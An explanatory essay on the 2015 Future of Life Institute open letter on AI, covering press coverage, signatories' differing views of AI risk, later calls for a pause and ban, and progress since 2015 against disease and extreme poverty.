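Sofge added an update to his Popular Science article the same day. He conceded that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps had underestimated how panicked Musk was. He made the correction grudgingly, complaining that journalists now had another "bombshell of a quote" from someone who wasn't an AI researcher. But it matters for his argument, because he had accused reporters of inventing a connection between the letter and fears of the end of civilization, and Musk, who was paying for the research, had now made that connection himself.

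Musk's money did not commit FLI to his view. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that when the institute announced grants to 37 teams that July, Tegmark said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues", not that it would happen.

### A text for people who disagreed

The best explanation of the letter's mild wording comes from Bloomberg, where Dina Bass and Jack Clark reported in February 2015 that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between researchers who saw superintelligent AI as a serious existential risk and others who did not. The second group included Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided media attention to the risks was maligning the field.

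The two groups held very different views of AI's dangers. According to CSER, the early signatories included Nick Bostrom, who had made the case for worry in his book *Superintelligence* a few months before, and the safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. Etzioni had publicly rejected Hawking's and Musk's fears a month before he signed. In passages quoted in UW CSE's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that they confused intelligence with autonomy, and compared an AI pursuing its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations.

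Other signatories were equally unworried. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, welcomed Musk's gift and the "long-overdue attention" to safety, but told Oregon State University that the realistic dangers were mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks. He thought machines that become self-aware and try to exterminate people were science fiction. In March 2015, in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yann LeCun stressed how hard human-level AI would be to build. Yoshua Bengio said people in his field did worry about "the fear-mongering that is happening", partly because someone who believed it might attack researchers.

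All the signatories could accept the phrase "potential pitfalls." Bostrom could take it to include extinction, and Dietterich could take it to mean software that fails at a bad moment. The letter therefore needed the vagueness that makes it look so harmless, or both groups would not have signed. Neither "scientists fear AI takeover" nor "scientists dismiss AI takeover" could have correctly reported what the signatories believed, because they had agreed on research and left the size of the danger open.

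Krakovna made much the same point that May, quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found that skeptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans, and differed in emphasis. That was a fair description of the policy dispute in 2015, but it later stopped being accurate.

### The Luddite award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, nominated "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse for its annual Luddite Award. Its press release named Musk and Hawking among them (ITIF, 2015). In the accompanying report, ITIF argued that fully autonomous AI was "more like a century than a decade" away and that scare stories would make it harder to win support for research funding (quoted in Price, 2015, *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite' for comparing artificial intelligence*).

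Gizmodo Australia traced the nomination to FLI's letter and defended the signatories, but it also said they had warned that AI might escape control and become "an apocalyptic threat". Sofge and Tegmark had attacked that reading in January. By the end of the year, people on both sides of the argument were treating the letter as a warning of doom.

Russell and Tegmark (2015) answered ITIF on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, writing that the goal was "not to slow down AI research, but to ensure its continuation" by keeping AI beneficial. They argued that the hardest safety questions might take decades to solve, so a distant danger was no reason to wait. In response to ITIF's worry about progress, they wrote that without those answers, localized failures of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", might weaken public confidence in AI and slow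 research. On funding, they pointed out that AI was attracting more investment than ever, including the $1 billion that Musk and others had just promised to a new organization called OpenAI.

They made the stronger argument about money, but they did not deny that they were worried. They claimed Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener as predecessors because both had seen that superhuman AI could be a problem for humanity. ITIF's timetable also looks less plausible now. Fortune (2025) reported that the more aggressive estimates put superintelligence in the late 2020s, though there was no consensus.

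The alarmists won the award in January 2016 with 27% of a public vote among ten nominees. In the announcement (ITIF, 2016), ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that "of course" neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but he blamed them for the effect of their words on everyone else.

### Studies of AI in the news

Academic research on the period gives some support to both readings. Fast and Horvitz analyzed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare, according to a summary in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). The priorities document also quotes questions by Horvitz. Most of the January reports likewise combined concern and hope, but a trend over three decades in one newspaper isn't enough to judge whether reporters treated a particular letter fairly.

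*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces the public warnings about AI from 2014 to 2018 and the well-known people who made them. Galanos accepted that these people were experts in other fields but considered their knowledge of AI "questionable". A later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, singled out Hawking and Musk for popularizing doomsday scenarios and influencing discussions of AI policy. This supports Sofge's complaint about whom reporters quoted, but it is much weaker evidence that the worry itself was uninformed, since Russell, who shared it, had co-written the field's standard textbook.

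### The letters of 2023 and 2025

FLI later became much more openly alarmed. In March 2023 it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The dangers it listed included propaganda, the automation of jobs and a loss of control over civilization. More than 30,000 people signed the appeal, including Musk, Russell and Bengio. That year the journalist Joshua Brustein contrasted the appeal with the upbeat 2015 letter, which had asked for more research alongside AI's progress rather than a pause.

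In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and with public support. Tegmark told the press that "experts want to ban it". Some of the 2015 signatories did not sign the new call. Futurism's *Steves Unite* listed Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the notable absentees.

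The alarmed reporters of 2015 had identified the concern that would drive FLI's later campaigns. But Russell and Tegmark wrote that year that they did not want to slow AI research, and there is no good reason to think they were hiding a plan to stop it. AI had advanced enormously by 2023, and others also changed their minds about slowing down. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary.

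The clearest warning of doom came in May 2023 from a different organization, the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis, who had all signed the 2015 letter, signed this statement too, as did James Manyika, who is thanked in the priorities document for his comments.

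However, these signatures can't be used to interpret the earlier letter. Bengio is the best example, because his opinion in early 2015 is on record. He was then worried about people who spread claims of extreme danger, although he signed such a claim eight years later. Reporters who described him in January 2015 as warning of the end of humanity would have been wrong about his views at the time.

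## How has the hope of ending disease and poverty fared since 2015?

Hawking repeated the hope of ending disease and poverty in 2016 and 2017, both times with a warning. Two other signatories, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, have since expressed much greater hopes than those in the letter while leading companies that develop AI. Health workers have nearly eradicated one disease, largely with water filters and education, but progress against extreme poverty has almost stopped.

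### How the claim grew

Hawking gave the first speech on 19 October 2016, at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research center in Cambridge. He followed the letter's argument closely and, like the letter, admitted that nobody could predict what people might do with minds "amplified by AI". Then he said that "surely we will aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty". "Surely" sounds more confident than "not unfathomable", but Hawking was describing what people would try to do, not their chances of success. In that respect the line is closer to the 2014 article, where an end to disease and poverty was "high on anyone's list".

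Hawking added a warning almost at once. He repeated the 2014 article's line that success in creating AI might be the last event in history, and mentioned autonomous weapons, economic disruption and an AI whose will conflicts with ours. The University of Cambridge published the full transcript, but opened its announcement by claiming that AI "has the power to eradicate poverty and disease" or to hasten the end of civilization. Hawking had not said that AI had this power. The Telegraph had similarly strengthened the letter's sentence in January 2015.

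Hawking used nearly the same words on 6 November 2017 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. According to IBTimes UK, he again said that people would "aim to finally eradicate disease and poverty", but the bad alternative was now the "worst" event in the history of civilization instead of the last. Some headlines gave both the hope and the danger, unlike any of the ten compared earlier. Fortune published Detrick's *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (2017), and the broadcaster Voice of America ran *Stephen Hawking Says Technology Could End Poverty But Urges Caution* (2017). It was easier for editors to include both this time because Hawking had put them into one short speech.

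Hassabis, the sixth name on the letter's early list, gave this hope a timeframe in April 2025, when he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He told CBS News that he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He reasoned that designing a single drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could "maybe" cut the time to months or even weeks. In May 2026 he told Google's annual developer conference that the company wanted to reimagine drug discovery "with the goal of one day solving all disease". Victoria Song, who reported the remark for The Verge, noted that he made it with a completely straight face. This is a weaker forecast than the one he gave CBS because "one day" sets no deadline.

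At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said without hedging that Optimus, the humanoid robot the company is developing, "will actually eliminate poverty", and that there was "only one way" to do so and to give everyone amazing medical care. The Post Millennial reported that shareholders had just approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock if the company met its targets over ten years. One target is to sell a million Optimus robots. Musk may well believe what he said, but he was promoting a product to shareholders, and his pay depends partly on the robot's sales.

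| Date | Who | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | the letter's signatories | ending disease and poverty is "not unfathomable" | proof that it is impossible |
| October 2016 | Hawking | people will "surely" aim for it | people giving up the aim |
| April 2025 | Hassabis | the end of disease could be within reach in a decade | no end in sight by 2035 |
| November 2025 | Musk | Optimus "will actually eliminate poverty" | poverty persisting once such robots are common |
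| May 2026 | Hassabis | the goal is "one day solving all disease" | almost nothing, since it is a goal |

### Disease since 2015

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated, meaning ended worldwide. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it gone in 1980, long before modern AI. When a country ends a disease only within its own borders, officials call that elimination.

Cameroon's experience with guinea worm shows why the distinction matters. The WHO certified the country free of the parasite in 2007, but Cameroon found it again in 2019, after it had spread back from neighboring Chad. By 2025, Cameroon had almost two-thirds of the world's known infections, all of them in animals, according to *Guinea Worm Wrap-Up #330* (2026) from the Carter Center, the non-profit that leads the eradication campaign.

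Guinea worm is nonetheless the human disease closest to being eradicated, as smallpox was. In 1986 it infected an estimated 3.5 million people. Countries reported 15 human cases in 2024 and 10 in 2025, the fewest ever: four in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. But the number of infected animals, mostly dogs, rose slightly over the same year, from 664 to 684. Animal infections matter because the WHO changed its criteria in 2023. Eradication now requires at least three consecutive years without adult female worms in people or animals anywhere in the world, as Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues explain in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. Even if no person caught guinea worm again, the campaign would still need years to eliminate it in dogs and cats.

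At least 61 cases of wild polio have been reported so far in 2026, up from 52 in all of 2025. The virus still circulates continuously in only two countries, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's official count, in *Polio this week* (2026), was 35 cases in Afghanistan and five in Pakistan as of 7 October, compared with 21 and 31 in all of 2025. Later reports put the totals at 50 in Afghanistan in early November (Herriman, 2026, *Polio*) and 11 in Pakistan on 1 December (Herriman, 2026, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*).

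Afghan officials blamed new polio cases on the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Yet genetic tests linked three of Pakistan's cases to Afghanistan, so the virus evidently crosses the border in both directions. Other countries have outbreaks of virus descended from the weakened strain in oral vaccine, which can regain the ability to paralyze where too few children are immunized. The Democratic Republic of the Congo had 64 such cases by early October, up from seven in 2025.

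Broader measures look better. In November, the WHO said in a press release carried by allAfrica (2026) that 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020. These diseases, such as guinea worm, are infections that mostly affect poor people in hot countries. About 1.41 billion people still needed treatment or other help for them in 2024, 36% fewer than in 2010.

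None of these figures covers cancer or heart disease, which don't spread from person to person as polio does. Even if doctors could cure every case of cancer, new cases would still appear. Strict eradication therefore hardly fits much of what the signatories called "disease". Hassabis's "solving" is probably the better word, though it is harder to check whether a disease has been solved than whether it has been eradicated.

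### Poverty since 2015

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live in extreme poverty. The Bank defines this as living on less than $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The share has not changed since 2019.

Older poverty figures for 2015 can mislead because the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day in June 2025. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that this added 125 million people to the Bank's estimates without anyone becoming poorer. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* uses the $3.00 line throughout and reports that the share of people below it has fallen by only three percentage points since 2015, which implies that it was about 13% when the letter came out.

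Most of the decline in extreme poverty happened before 2015. According to the World Bank's *Poverty*, about 2.3 billion people lived in extreme poverty in 1990, and economic growth in East and South Asia accounts for much of the fall since then. If the pace of 2000–13 had continued, 243 million fewer people would be poor today. The UN expects the share of people in extreme poverty to slip to about 9% by 2030, but the World Bank warns that, at the past decade's growth rates, both the share and the number will be higher than now.

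The letter didn't define poverty, so the number of people who remain poor depends on which poverty line is used. At $8.30 a day, 3.7 billion people are still poor, nearly half of humanity. Ending extreme poverty would be a major achievement, but it would leave most of those people below the $8.30 line.

### What AI has contributed

AI could help end disease and poverty in stages, first by giving researchers a better tool, then by giving patients a better treatment, and finally by reducing the number of people who are ill or poor. Much of the excitement about AI in medicine is about the first stage, while the letter's signatories were hoping for the last.

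AlphaFold, for which Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, so knowing its shape helps chemists choose what to try. This is a real scientific advance, but researchers still have to develop the medicines.

By February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded to build on that work, had cancer drugs in preclinical testing, the stage before patients receive a drug. It hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". That figure is his expectation for finding drugs, not a measured improvement in health. Many drugs that look promising before human trials fail in them, and however quickly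 a drug is designed, researchers must still follow patients for months or years to learn whether it works.

The most serious optimistic case on poverty comes from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, which describes AI as "a rare path to greater prosperity" for developing economies at a time when development is at its slowest in 75 years. The Bank looked at how firms and governments in those countries already use AI and where the largest gains might lie. The report provides evidence that AI is useful in poor countries and forecasts that it could raise incomes, but it does not count the people who have escaped poverty because of AI.

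The flat poverty rate doesn't show that AI has failed. The pandemic, debt, war and extreme weather all pushed poverty up, and a global total doesn't separate AI's effect from theirs. Poverty might have been a little worse without AI.

### Is more intelligence enough?

Even if ending disease and poverty takes intelligence, as the letter's premise implies, more of it may not be enough.

Guinea worm is a hard case for the argument. People catch it mainly by drinking water that contains water fleas carrying the larvae. Around a year later the worm comes out through the skin, and a sufferer who wades into a pond can start the cycle again. No vaccine or curative drug exists, and Hopkins and colleagues emphasize that eradication would come without one. Health workers have instead handed out cloth filters, taught people to keep patients out of the water, treated ponds with a chemical that kills the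 larvae, tied up dogs and paid rewards for reported cases. These remedies are mostly simple, but getting them to every village and persuading people to use them took decades.

The remaining problems are largely of the same kind. The Carter Center (2026) traced an Ethiopian case in January 2026 to a patient who had often drunk unfiltered water from forest ponds while gathering wood. About a third of day laborers on Ethiopia's commercial farms don't use filters. In Mali, fighting kept health workers out of almost a quarter of the affected places in 2025, and the program there has asked for a "Guinea Worm Cease-Fire". Sudan has not had a confirmed home-grown case since 2002, but the WHO can't certify it while a war prevents inspection. Donald Hopkins, a veteran of the campaign, said political will "can't be bought or imported".

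Polio is an even clearer example. Scientists have had an effective vaccine since 1955, but children in Khyber and Helmand are still at risk because vaccinators don't reach all of them.

Governments also know ways to relieve poverty that they don't pay for. The UN found that, of the main kinds of social spending, direct cash and similar transfers reach the poorest best. On average, 32% of that money goes to the poorest fifth of the population, compared with 21% of education spending and 18% of health spending. Yet 3.8 billion people have no social protection. Rich countries' grants for poverty reduction fell by 8.7% between 2023 and 2024, to $19.1 billion, or 0.02% of their national income. Spread over everyone in extreme poverty, that would be about $24 a year each. People have long told donors to give more, so the same advice from a more intelligent adviser may not change what they give.

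However, defenders of the letter's argument can reasonably reply that money, logistics and institutions aren't fixed. If Hassabis is right about the cost of drug discovery, companies could afford to work on diseases whose sufferers can't pay much. The World Bank argues that AI could help governments and firms in poor countries work better, which is a claim about delivering remedies rather than inventing them. Even the guinea worm campaign needed research. After 2012, scientists had to work out that dogs were keeping the parasite going, and that people and animals could catch it from undercooked fish. In South Sudan, the program now uses location data on infected wild animals to decide which ponds to treat.

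Intelligent people who know the remedy so often fail to use it, and this is the part of the problem that more intelligence is least certain to fix. The letter's premise that what civilization offers is a product of intelligence doesn't explain this failure, even though peace agreements and honest ministries are in a sense products of intelligence too. The World Bank says economic growth is necessary for ending poverty but "not enough" without infrastructure, institutions, and investment in people's health and education. It expects 87% of the extreme poor in 2030 to live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict and fragility, or in both.

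This is also a problem for Musk's promise. The World Bank says that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their capacity to work. Robots could make the world far richer but lower wages, and so leave these households worse off unless someone shares out the gains. The priorities document raised this worry about unequal wealth in 2015.

The argument from intelligence gives a reason to think AI could help a great deal, but a poor reason to expect that it will end disease or poverty without political effort. The signatories made the much weaker claim that ending them is conceivable, which eleven years of slow progress can't refute. Only proof that the goal is impossible could do that, and the eradication of smallpox had already shown that people can end at least one disease. Hassabis's April 2025 forecast, by contrast, will have been wrong if most major diseases are nowhere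 near ending in 2035.
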